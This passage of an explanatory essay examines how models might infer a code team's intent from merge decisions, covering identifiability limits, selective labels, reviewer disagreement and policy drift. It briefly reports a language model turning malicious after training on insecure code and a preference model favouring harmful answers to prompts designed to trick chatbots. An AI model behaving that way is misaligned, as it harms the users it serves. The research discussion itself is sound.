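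Qi and colleagues found evidence of such agreement. They gave Claude Opus, a general-purpose language model, 40 pairs of performance fixes. Each pair contained one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, so neither the offset nor the agent's identity could help the model choose. The model saw the titles, descriptions, file lists and parts of the changed code, but no history of the team's decisions. When asked which fix it would merge, it chose the one the team had merged in 33 pairs. Always choosing the fix with the larger share of deleted lines would have matched the team's choice in 24 pairs.

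The model's stated reasons concerned readability, exaggerated claims and unnecessary machinery, such as a new cache the problem didn't need. Most teams would recognise these as general standards of good engineering. With only 40 pairs, the true success rate could be from about 68% to 91%. Some of the merged code may also have been in the model's training data. Even so, the result suggests that a reader with good general judgement can predict many decisions without knowing anything about the team. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned that team's intent.

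### How many decisions a small team has

A team needs a history long enough to distinguish its own weights from chance. Yoshioka and colleagues followed the common rule of thumb that a regression needs at least 15 cases of the rarer outcome per term. Their models had 96 terms, so each needed at least 1,440 such cases. They therefore left Cursor and Claude Code out of their comparison of agents. Cursor had 1,541 requests in total, but fewer than 1,440 had the rarer outcome.

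For a team that accepts 80% of requests, the rule implies the following:

| Weights to learn | Rejections needed | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 75 |
| 5 | 75 | 375 |
| 46, as in the main model of Zhang and colleagues | 690 | 3,450 |

Few teams have this much history. Dey and Mockus studied 3,601 repositories behind popular npm packages. By January 2019, 14.9% had received 100 or more requests, and 8.2% had received just one. A team with 100 requests, 20 of them rejected, could estimate one weight. If only 4% of rejections concern unwanted features, as in the study by Ehsani and colleagues, a team with the same 20% rejection rate would need about 1,875 requests to get 15 clear examples.

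A very strong preference can show up sooner. If the small-device team rejects 20% of requests overall but has rejected all eight that added a dependency, that is unlikely to be chance. The rule of thumb matters more for mild preferences and for models that search through many features at once.

A team can also start from the general weights and adjust them as its own decisions accumulate, a method called partial pooling. In a simple version, the estimate for one team's weight is

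general weight + k × (team's own estimate − general weight), with k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true weights across teams, and s² is the variance of the error in the team's own estimate. Suppose the general weight for adding a dependency is −0.5, and the estimate from the small-device team's few decisions is −2.0. If τ is 0.5 and s is 1, k is 0.2 and the combined estimate is −0.8. With 16 times as many decisions and the same team estimate, s falls to about 0.25, k rises to 0.8 and the combined estimate becomes −1.7.

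Partial pooling lowers the average error across teams, but it works worst for teams with unusual preferences. Until the small-device team has a long record, the method will treat much of its strong dislike of dependencies as noise, and an agent relying on the estimate will keep proposing packages that are too large for a door lock.

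## Why one history fits several intents

A longer history improves estimates of a team's weights only if the features vary separately. When they always occur together, no number of decisions can show which the team cares about.

### Eight decisions and three rules

Suppose the small-device team has made these eight decisions:

| Request | New dependency | Author | Added size | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
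| Date format, using an outside package | Yes | Newcomer | 900 KB | Rejected |
| Chart export | Yes | Newcomer | 1,400 KB | Rejected |
| Encrypted storage | Yes | Newcomer | 650 KB | Rejected |
| Date format, in plain code | No | Veteran | 2 KB | Accepted |
| Fix for a crash on empty readings | No | Veteran | 1 KB | Accepted |
| Support for a humidity sensor | No | Veteran | 12 KB | Accepted |
| Battery level | No | Veteran | 8 KB | Accepted |
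| Clearer error messages | No | Veteran | 3 KB | Accepted |

Three rules fit all eight decisions: "no new dependencies", "no newcomers" and "keep it small" (reject anything that adds more than 500 KB).

Two more requests would distinguish the rules. In one, a veteran adds a 10 KB dependency. In the other, a veteran adds an 800 KB file of sensor calibration data and no dependency.

| Rule | Small dependency from a veteran | Large data file from a veteran |
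|---|---|---|
| No new dependencies | Reject | Accept |
| No newcomers | Accept | Accept |
| Keep it small | Accept | Reject |

Each rule predicts a different pair of decisions, so the team's answers would rule out at least two of the three. If the team rejected both requests, all three rules would be wrong, and the team might have separate objections to dependencies and to size.

Many other rules also fit the history. A request can have or lack each of the three properties, which makes eight combinations. The history contains only the combination with all three properties and the one with none. A complete rule must also decide the other six, and there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to do that, so 64 rules fit the history. Adding eight thousand more decisions of the same two kinds would not reduce that number. Decisions on the two test cases would reduce it to 16.

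A statistical model trained on this history will still produce one answer. For example, a logistic regression might start from log odds of 3 and add one weight for each property a request has. Its predictions for the eight requests depend only on the sum of the three weights. If the sum is −6, the accepted requests get a 95% chance of acceptance and the rejected ones 5%, whether one property has the whole −6 or each has −2. Training often includes a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours the even split. A request with only one of the properties then has log odds of 1, or a 73% chance, so the model predicts that the team will accept both test cases. The rule "no newcomers" gives the same two predictions, though nothing in the history favours that rule over the others.

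### From decisions to goals

Even if the team accepted the large data file, "keep it small" could still be its goal. Perhaps the maintainers check the list of dependencies, assume that every package is large and never look at the size of data files. They would then reject the small dependency and accept the large file, as would a team that dislikes dependencies on principle. The two teams would make the same decision on every request, but only the team that wants to keep the project small would want a warning about the data file.

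Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner p is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's knowledge, habits and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, the complete list of what the person does in every situation:

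p(R) = π

An observer sees the behaviour and wants to know R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, to keep the problem separate from a shortage of data. For the small-device team, this would mean knowing the decision on every possible pull request, including both test cases.

The paper first proves that every reward function fits the policy π. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless, so the policy alone can't rule out any goal. The paper also cites a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an agent does without knowing which reward function is right, its loss under some reward function would be at least half of the worst possible loss.

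The usual remedy is Occam's razor, or preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces π must contain enough information to generate π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit, because a few extra instructions are enough to build each of them from π. Applied to the team, they are:

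| What the team wants | How the maintainers decide |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They follow a fixed list of decisions |
| To make exactly the decisions on the list | They do what they most want |
| To avoid exactly the decisions on the list | They do what they least want |

Suppose a team wants a small library and mostly acts accordingly. Its decisions also fit a team that wants a bloated library and mostly acts against its own wishes. A program that models the team needs almost no extra length to reverse both the goal and the planner, the part that turns goals into decisions. Favoring the simpler explanation therefore can't separate a plausible goal from its opposite.

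The last step is that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it. First, a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every human bias in every situation, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Second, it depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which differ between cultures and even within one person over time. Third, people have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and have not found one.

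This step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest. The behaviour to be explained is complicated, so a sensible explanation can be long and still be the shortest available. The shortest explanation of thousands of decisions might be "wants a small library but overlooks data files", and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. But the difference might be only a few instructions, and program length depends on the programming language, so another language could reverse the order. The proof that every goal fits and the near tie between a goal and its opposite do not depend on the conjecture.

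Nobody would seriously suspect the small-device team of wanting a bloated library. People rule out readings like this without noticing, using assumptions that did not come from the team's decisions. The possibility that maintainers overlook data files is much harder to rule out, because that is an ordinary mistake.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

An agent doesn't always need to know which goal is the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when it does. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns the true reward function R* into whatever the learner observes. Even with unlimited data, the learner can't tell R* from another reward function R′ if f(R′) = f(R*). A second function, g, stands for what someone wants to compute from the reward function, such as the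 best plan. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R′) = f(R*) always implies g(R′) = g(R*)

or, in words, if every goal that fits the data leads to the same result in use.

For example, one team might care only about the library's size at release, while another likes each kilobyte a change removes and dislikes each kilobyte a change adds just as much. Over a whole release, the second team's likes and dislikes add up to the total change in size, so both teams prefer the same plans. An agent that mistook one team for the other would still choose the right plans. This is a simple case of potential shaping, a way of altering a reward function. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it leaves the best plans unchanged.

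This is why a history can be good enough for sorting a review queue but not for guiding a coding agent. All 64 rules sort the queue equally well as long as every request has either all three properties or none. But an agent that a veteran launches might add a large data file under her account, and the rules can disagree about a request like this, which has only some of the properties.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. If two intents would have led to the same history, any statistic or predictor computed from that history alone will be the same for both. A larger model can therefore help only by bringing in information from elsewhere. A second source of data, or behaviour in several tasks, may distinguish goals that the first source cannot. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that observing more tasks does not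 necessarily resolve ambiguity that comes from people's mistakes.

The ambiguity of the data also depends on how we assume people act on their goals, because f includes that assumption. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) applies the same definitions to agents whose choice between a sooner and a later reward can change as the sooner one approaches. A team may be this kind of agent if it sincerely plans to keep its library small but merges a bulky quick fix before every deadline.

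### Assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree, so people must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will make it possible to infer a person's goals.

A common assumption is noisy rationality: people usually choose what they want, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If accepting a change is worth v to the team and rejecting it is worth 0, the chance of acceptance is

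P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βv))

where β measures how reliably the maintainers act on their goals. With β = 1, they accept 88% of changes worth 2 and 12% of those worth −2. Requiring β to be positive is a modest assumption, and it already excludes the team that wants a bloated library and keeps acting against its wishes.

Noisy rationality works well for random mistakes but fails for systematic ones. If a maintainer in a hurry merges one large change out of fifty, the model can still infer that the team dislikes large changes. But if maintainers overlook the size of every data file, the model will infer that the team doesn't mind large data files, and each further merge of one will make that conclusion look more certain.

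Some researchers have therefore modelled particular biases. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. A model of the small-device team could include the possibility that reviewers overlook file sizes, but only if somebody thinks of it first. Even then, decisions alone would not show whether the reviewers overlook file sizes or don't care about them.

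### What language models already know

General knowledge of people can also rule out explanations for a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she likes small classes, and nobody would guess that she prefers names near the start of the alphabet. A standard preference model treats the two explanations as equally plausible.

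Language models seem to have learned much of this knowledge from text. Wojtowicz and colleagues had one list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and then condense those reasons into a few dimensions. For moral dilemmas, one dimension ran from public exposure to privacy. They then trained a preference model that could assign weights only to those dimensions. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this model predicted people's other choices significantly better than a model restricted to random dimensions.

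For the small-device team, such a method would discard most of the 64 rules as too odd to be anyone's policy. It would probably keep all three main ones, because teams do object to dependencies, distrust newcomers and limit size. The library's purpose might then favour "keep it small", since a language model can use the fact that door locks have little storage. But this inference relies on what such teams usually want, so it will be least reliable for a team with unusual wishes.

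A model may also fail to use this knowledge when it learns from labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which a language model trained to write insecure code then behaved maliciously in matters unrelated to code. Language models usually give a reasonable explanation when asked for one in words. Training on thousands of accept and reject labels may therefore lead a model to a different conclusion than it would reach if someone showed it the decisions and asked what the team wanted.

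### Predicting experts without explaining them

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they studied expert judgement. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) had judges rate people on traits such as intelligence, using a fixed set of facts about each person. He then looked for the weighted sum of those facts that best matched each judge's ratings. For one judge, who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine facts, the weighted sum correlated 0.95 with the ratings. Hoffman also had this judge rate the same people again some days later, and found that the reliability of the judge's own ratings was only 0.88.

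Hoffman warned that even a model that perfectly predicted a judge's decisions would not reveal how the judge thinks. He gave the example of two formulas, X + Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²). They always give the same result for positive values, so no set of judgements could show which one a judge used. He called such models paramorphic, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so a chemist who determines only their composition can't tell them apart.

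One of Hoffman's cases suggests that experts may not know their own method either. A counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and described an elaborate procedure, in which some scores counted only in pairs and most mattered only when they were extreme. A model that followed this description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. The psychologist's judgement may have been simpler than he believed, or the sum may have approximated a complicated process. The correlations can't show which is true, and Hoffman noted that this was a single case.

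Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 personality test scores for each of 861 patients. He modelled each psychologist's judgements as a weighted sum of the scores, without using the true diagnoses. 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, with an average correlation with the true diagnoses of 0.31 against 0.28. A model always applies the same weights, whereas people get tired and distracted. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined many such studies and also found that the models did better than the people.

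The models' success is poor evidence that they captured each expert's policy and removed the noise. Most of that success came from using relevant scores and adding them up consistently. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test in which Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights, requiring only that each score count in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients, the random models reached an average correlation of 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. Giving every score the same weight did better than either, at 0.34.

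Very different weights can produce similar results. Dawes points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated and equally variable. So a model that gives a pull request's size twice the weight of its dependencies will rank many requests in much the same order as a model with the opposite weights. The two will differ most on unusual requests, such as a tiny dependency or a huge data file.

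Goldberg's result suggests that a model of a team's decisions could be more consistent than the maintainers, but it would remove only their random errors. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model of several judges will reproduce any misconception they share. For example, if all the maintainers overlook data files, a model of their decisions will reproduce that oversight.

### Changes that nobody proposed

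No veteran proposed a new dependency in the eight-decision history, perhaps because veterans already know that the team avoids large packages. The better contributors know a convention, the fewer violations the record will contain, and a preference that everyone respects may leave no rejections at all. The veterans' restraint also makes dependencies and newcomers coincide in the table.

Similar gaps in evidence affect many decisions about people. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. Only a released defendant can fail to return to court, so the record contains no such outcome for anyone the judge detained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the judge may set a bail amount that the defendant then pays or doesn't pay, so the outcome can depend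 on two people's decisions.

A code change also has to get past both a contributor and a maintainer. The record contains no decision on a change the contributor decides not to propose, and if the maintainer rejects a change, the record doesn't show how it would have worked in practice. For example, the small-device team never found out whether the encrypted storage it rejected would have caused trouble on a door lock.

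It is hard to tell whether a model would choose better than the maintainers. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty from his work on small loans. When a model rejected a borrower whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But when the model approved someone the officer had turned down, there was no loan, and so no repayment record to check.

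Suppose a model would merge 85 of a team's last 100 requests. The team merged 75 of those 85, and 5 of the 75 later caused problems. Nobody knows whether the other 10 would have caused problems too, so the model's failure rate could be anywhere from 6% (5 of 85) to 18% (15 of 85). More analysis of the same record can't narrow that range without further assumptions.

Researchers have found partial ways around the problem. The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues uses differences between decision-makers, since lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would detain. D'Amour explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which narrows the range by combining outcomes from human decisions made with AI assistance and outcomes from those made without it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) fills in some of the missing outcomes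 using cases on which experts consistently agree. For example, if maintainers had rejected every large package for years, a model could assume that such packages would have caused problems. That is reasonable if the maintainers' agreement comes from expertise, but it could also come from an old habit or a shared mistake.

All of these methods start from cases that somebody decided. They don't reveal how the team would judge a change that contributors never proposed.

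Coding agents can widen the gap if they filter their own proposals. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes systems in which a fast component decides which candidate actions to carry out and then learns only from those. The share of each kind of action in its training data follows

p_train(i) ∝ p_cand(i) × e(i)

where p_cand is the share of that kind among the candidates and e is the chance that the system carries it out. If an agent considers 1,000 changes, 200 of them with a new dependency, and submits all the others but only 1% of those 200, then 2 of its 802 submissions will add a dependency. The share has fallen from 20% to 0.25%. If the agent submits none of them, it will never discover that the team has moved to larger devices and now welcomes outside packages.

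*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of a model retrained only on the cases it accepts. The model gives each case the score θx and accepts it if the score is at least 0. With any positive θ, it accepts only cases where x = 1, and in the example these all turn out well. Retraining on them pushes θ to the highest value allowed, so the model becomes as confident as it can be without any data on the outcomes of the cases it rejected.

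*Does Scaling Toward AGI* recommends giving every kind of candidate some minimum chance of being tried. A coding agent that did this would occasionally submit a change it predicts the team will reject, which would take up a reviewer's time.

### Narrowing the candidates

The most informative request is one for which the remaining rules give different answers. Each yes-or-no answer divides the rules into two groups, so n answers can separate at most 2ⁿ of them. Two well-chosen requests are enough to distinguish the three main rules, and six, one for each combination missing from the history, would distinguish all 64. In ordinary work, those six combinations might take years to appear.

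Researchers can test a trained model in the same way, by changing one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for preference models, which predict which of two answers people will like better. It created pairs of answers that isolated a single surface feature, such as length, and compared the models' choices with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons. The pairs were designed to expose biases toward surface features, so the error rate on ordinary answers could be quite different.

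Someone testing a model of the small-device team could take an accepted request and change only its author, then restore the author and add an 800 KB file. If the predicted chance of acceptance dropped after the first change, that would show the model relies on who wrote the code. Finding out whether the team does too would require asking the maintainers to judge the same pair of requests.

Maintainers can answer questions about hypothetical requests before anyone writes the code. To help us tell a goal from an oversight, a question has to include the fact they may have missed, for example: "This file would add 800 KB to the installed library. Do you still want it?" Maintainers who had overlooked the size may change their minds, while those who don't care about size will give the same answer as before.

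Even a confirmed rule can serve more than one goal. The team might want a small library because its devices have little storage, or because they download updates over a slow connection. A large file that compresses well would suit the second goal but not the first. An agent could wait to see whether the team accepts such a file, or ask why the library has to be small.

The answers are also evidence and can be wrong. Hoffman's psychologist described his own method less accurately than a simple sum did, and maintainers may also misjudge how much each consideration matters to them. Correcting a specific guess may be easier than describing a whole policy. In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants saw short statements about what each of their choices seemed to reveal, and could confirm, remove or adjust them. These corrections improved the predictions further. However, the participants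 spoke for themselves, about dilemmas and films, which is simpler than speaking for a team.

A tool for maintainers could work similarly. After the team rejected the encrypted storage, the tool might list three possible reasons: the new dependency, the newcomer and the extra 650 KB. A maintainer could rule out the first two in a few seconds, even though thousands more decisions like the first eight would not have done so.

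## When reviewers disagree or the team changes its mind

Using a model to infer a team's intent assumes that the team has one. When a maintainer explains why the team rejected the encrypted storage, the explanation gives one person's reason. A colleague who also voted against it may have had a different reason, and someone else may have wanted to merge it.

### Three reviewers and two questions

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote on a change that would let the sensor library update itself over the network. Each accepts a change only if it seems safe and worth maintaining.

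| | Is it safe? | Is it worth maintaining? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Ben | Yes | No | Reject |
| Carla | No | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject |

A majority thinks the change is safe and a majority thinks it is worth maintaining, yet a majority rejects it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem affects any procedure that gives every member the same say and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. For some combinations of consistent individual opinions, such a procedure will fail to produce a complete and consistent group opinion.

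A model that learns from outcomes would infer that the team considers such changes unsafe, or that it considers them not worth maintaining. Two of the three reviewers disagree with the first explanation, and two disagree with the second. An agent could still get the change merged by acting on either explanation, since a safer version would win over Carla and a simpler one would win over Ben. But a contribution guide that called self-updating code unsafe would misstate what most of the team thinks.

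The dilemma could be fairly common. If each reviewer independently answers yes to each question 70% of the time, the majority answers yes to both questions for 61.5% of changes but votes to accept only 48.5%. About a quarter of all rejections are therefore changes for which the majority answered yes to both questions. Reviewers who read the same code tend to agree more than independent reviewers would, so the real share is probably smaller.

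### How projects settle opposing votes

Open-source projects seldom count votes this strictly. Hirao, Ihara and Matsumoto's *Pilot Study of Collective Decision-making in the Code Review Process* examined the first round of review for 66,393 patches (proposed changes) to Qt, a toolkit for building applications. The outcome followed the majority in only 59.5% of cases. That figure exaggerates the conflict, because more than half of the exceptions had only one vote, which was in favour, and the study included votes from automated tests.

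Patches with two votes for and one against are more revealing:

| Order of the votes | Patches | Merged in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| For, for, against | 894 | 4% |
| For, against, for | 220 | 44% |
| Against, for, for | 329 | 81% |

A patch was rarely merged after a late objection, but often merged after an early one. The first vote frequently came from an automated test, which may be why a negative one mattered less. Reviewers also asked for new versions of most of the unmerged patches, including 635 of the 894 in the top row.

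*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) studied 49,694 patches that had more than one reviewer, from two Qt projects and two projects of OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. Depending on the project, 15% to 37% of these patches received both positive and negative scores on the same version. Disagreement can't appear in the record when only one person reviews a patch, as happened with 18% of patches in one OpenStack project and 84% in one Qt project.

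In one Qt review, one reviewer gave a patch full approval and another blocked it because its scope was too narrow. They argued for five days. A month later the author, who had stayed out of the discussion, abandoned the patch and never submitted another to that project. A dataset would label this patch as rejected, although the reviewers never agreed.

### When the model doesn't know who decided

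A predictor trained without reviewers' names averages the decisions of everyone who reviewed. Suppose Ana accepts 90% of bulky features, Ben accepts 10%, and Ana reviews three quarters of these features. The model learns a 70% acceptance rate, which matches neither reviewer and will be wrong as soon as Ana goes on leave.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing name hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgement but is not part of the model's input. They studied models that learn from comparisons between two options, the method behind much chatbot training. Such a model gives each option a score s and assumes that

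P(a preferred to b) = e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b))

The paper proves that if hidden context affects the comparisons, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is compared equally often.

For example, suppose five maintainers are considering whether to add a new date format. Three care most about size, so their first choice is to leave the format out, their second is to write it in plain code, and their last is to use an outside package. The other two want the format in any form, but prefer plain code. The table shows how often each option wins a comparison.

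| | Against leaving it out | Against plain code | Against a package | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain code | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Outside package | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Plain code gets the highest score, although three of the five maintainers would rather leave the feature out. If the data had not included the package, leaving the feature out would have won 60% to 40%. The ranking of these two options therefore depends on whether anyone proposed a third that is nobody's favourite.

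Plain code may be a reasonable compromise, but the team never chose this way of counting votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the method can also reward dishonesty. If the three maintainers pretended to prefer the package to plain code, the averages would be 60% for leaving the feature out, 50% for the package and 40% for plain code, and they would get their way.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The poorer students lose far more from this than the majority gains. A team could make the same mistake if four maintainers found a bulky feature convenient and the fifth knew that it would make the software too large to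 fit on the door locks.

Hidden context does no such damage if it only adds random noise of the same kind to every option. The learned ranking then orders the options by their average value to the judges. So a reviewer's passing moods may do little harm, but two camps with different goals can distort the ranking. The paper proves that, in general, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

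Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that learns a range of scores for each option. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the model was missing information that affected the raters' choices.

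The researchers then used the low end of each range as the score. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for their best version. The best version was 66% accurate in judging helpfulness, and the ordinary model was 68% accurate.

A software team's agent could ask before writing a change if the scores for it range widely. But the range alone doesn't show whether two camps disagree or one maintainer is erratic. GitHub usually records who merged or closed a pull request, so a team can often give the model that person's name. The model then has fewer decisions to learn from for each reviewer, and the team may not yet know who will review a new request.

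### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Even a perfect model of a team's intent can't match a record of inconsistent decisions. Suppose a team receives 50 good changes and 50 bad ones, and its maintainers judge each kind correctly 80% of the time. They accept 40 of the good changes and 10 of the bad ones. A model that classifies every change correctly will agree with 80 of the 100 decisions and have an AUC of 0.80, and it could do better only by predicting the maintainers' mistakes.

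If other maintainers of equal skill then reviewed the 50 accepted changes, they would accept 32 of the 40 good ones and 2 of the 10 bad ones, for a total of 34, or 68%. Maintainers accepted the same share in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) when they reviewed 47 changes that their projects had already merged. A limit of 80% is therefore consistent with METR's result, but so are other limits. If 80 of the 100 changes were good, a 68% acceptance rate on second review would imply that maintainers judge correctly about 72% of the time, which would make the limit 72%.

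METR's test probably makes maintainers look less consistent than they are. The maintainers had no continuous integration results and could only accept a change or request revisions. On average, they rated the merged changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they were probably often asking for small corrections. With only 47 changes, the true share could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The limit on how accurately a model can predict a final decision to merge or close could therefore be well above 80%.

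Other repeated reviews are hard to find. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) found only two studies of how far reviewers agree. Two recent papers measured agreement on related tasks. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether 18 reported problems with software specifications were genuine. Pairs of reviewers agreed 61% of the time, which is little better than chance (kappa 0.13). They disagreed about intent, specifically which existing behaviour a modernised system should keep.

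The two raters in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) had a written standard. They examined 150 automated checks of repositories' rules and reached the same verdict on 94%. They agreed on 99.3% when judging whether a check matched the quoted text of its rule. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that written rules remove some of the disagreement that limits a predictor's accuracy.

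### Approvals given on trust

Reviewers also approve code they still want changed. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) observed ten developers at a software company think aloud during 34 real reviews. A vote of +2 meant the change was ready to merge, and +1 meant the reviewer approved but wanted someone else to look. Of the 25 votes of +1 or +2 in the study's list of outcomes (the text gives 26), 12 came with comments.

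Participants said they often trusted the author to deal with a comment without another review. One found it "very silly" to make a colleague wait for a second approval over a small issue. The company's review tool blocked merging until someone had marked each comment as resolved, but the author could do that.

Such an approval is partly a prediction about the author. The same code from a stranger or an agent might have received a −1. The study had only ten participants, all from one department, so it can't show how common this is elsewhere. The observer at the next desk may also have made the participants more careful than usual.

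### Intent that forms during review

People may start a review with different priorities. *Are We on the Same Page?* (2025) surveyed open-source contributors and maintainers and found that they broadly agreed on the aims of code review but weighted some of them differently. The code also often changes before it is merged. *An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required* (2025) found that up to 73% of merge requests (GitLab's equivalent of pull requests) had at least one line changed during review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that merged code often results from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and may no longer match the original problem description.

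Sometimes these exchanges produce a new standard. For *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Cassee and colleagues interviewed 20 software engineers about how they respond to reviews. Some described disputes that spread from two people to the whole team. One engineer said that if the team can't find common ground, it votes, and if the result applies more generally, the team adds it to its guidelines. The researchers call this codification. They relied on the engineers' accounts and did not observe any team doing it.

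A standard like this may state what everyone already wanted, or it may be new, and earlier decisions can help show which. Suppose the small-device team adopts a rule that error messages must include a numeric code. If the maintainers had already rejected nearly every message without a code, they probably shared an unwritten preference. If Ana had regularly accepted messages without codes and Ben had rejected them, the team formed its intent in the discussion, and no analysis of the earlier record could have found it. In that case, a model trained on decisions from before and after the discussion would learn a mild preference for codes, which the team as a whole never had.

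### Decisions from an abandoned policy

Teams also change their minds. Alami and colleagues cite Panichella and colleagues, who say that what reviewers look for changes as an organisation learns, for example about code that does several things at once, and that a model trained once may miss these changes. METR expects that open-source projects may change their standards considerably as agents write and review more of the code.

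Suppose the small-device team moved to devices with more storage a year ago. It used to accept 10% of changes that added a large package and now accepts 80%. If the history covers five years and such changes arrived at a steady rate, four fifths of the decisions come from the old policy. A model that counts all the decisions equally will estimate an acceptance rate of 24%.

A common remedy is to give recent decisions more weight:

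w = 2^(−a/h)

Here a is a decision's age and h is the half-life, the time after which a decision counts half as much. The cost is that the model has less data to work with. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted decisions would be as informative is

n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The table applies both formulas to a team that has made ten decisions a month for five years, rejecting 20% of requests, and that changed its policy a year ago.

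| Half-life | Equivalent decisions | Equivalent rejections | Share of the weight on the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 600 | 120 | 80% |
| 24 months | 484 | 97 | 64% |
| 6 months | 173 | 35 | 25% |
| 2 months | 58 | 12 | 2% |

With a half-life of six months, the estimate for large packages rises from 24% to about 62%, closer to the true 80%. But by the rule of thumb of 15 rejections per weight, the model can learn only two weights, down from eight with the full record. A half-life of two months nearly eliminates the old policy's influence but leaves too few rejections to learn even one weight.

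Recency weighting also discards rules that the team still holds but rarely has to enforce. If the team last rejected a package over its licence three years ago, a half-life of six months reduces that decision to 1/64 of its original weight. The maintainers may still care just as much about licences, and contributors may have stopped proposing such packages.

A more selective method would discount only the decisions that the new policy affects. After the move to larger devices, old rejections based on size no longer apply, but those based on licences or naming still do. Separating them requires the date of the policy change and the reason for each decision, and a bare history of accepted and rejected requests contains neither.

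## Turning history into written conventions

Several recent systems use a project's history to write rules for people and agents to read, such as "write small features in plain code". How far maintainers can trust such a rule depends on the evidence behind it. For the small-device team's date-format request, the evidence might be any of these:

| Evidence | What it might contain | What a system still has to infer |
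|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Rejected" | Which property mattered, and whether anyone objected at all |
| Accepted change | Forty lines of plain code | Which parts the team insisted on |
| Review comment | "Please don't add a package for this" | How far the objection extends, and often the reason |
| Written guide | "Keep the library small, because our devices have little storage" | Whether the team still follows it |

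### Principles from bare labels

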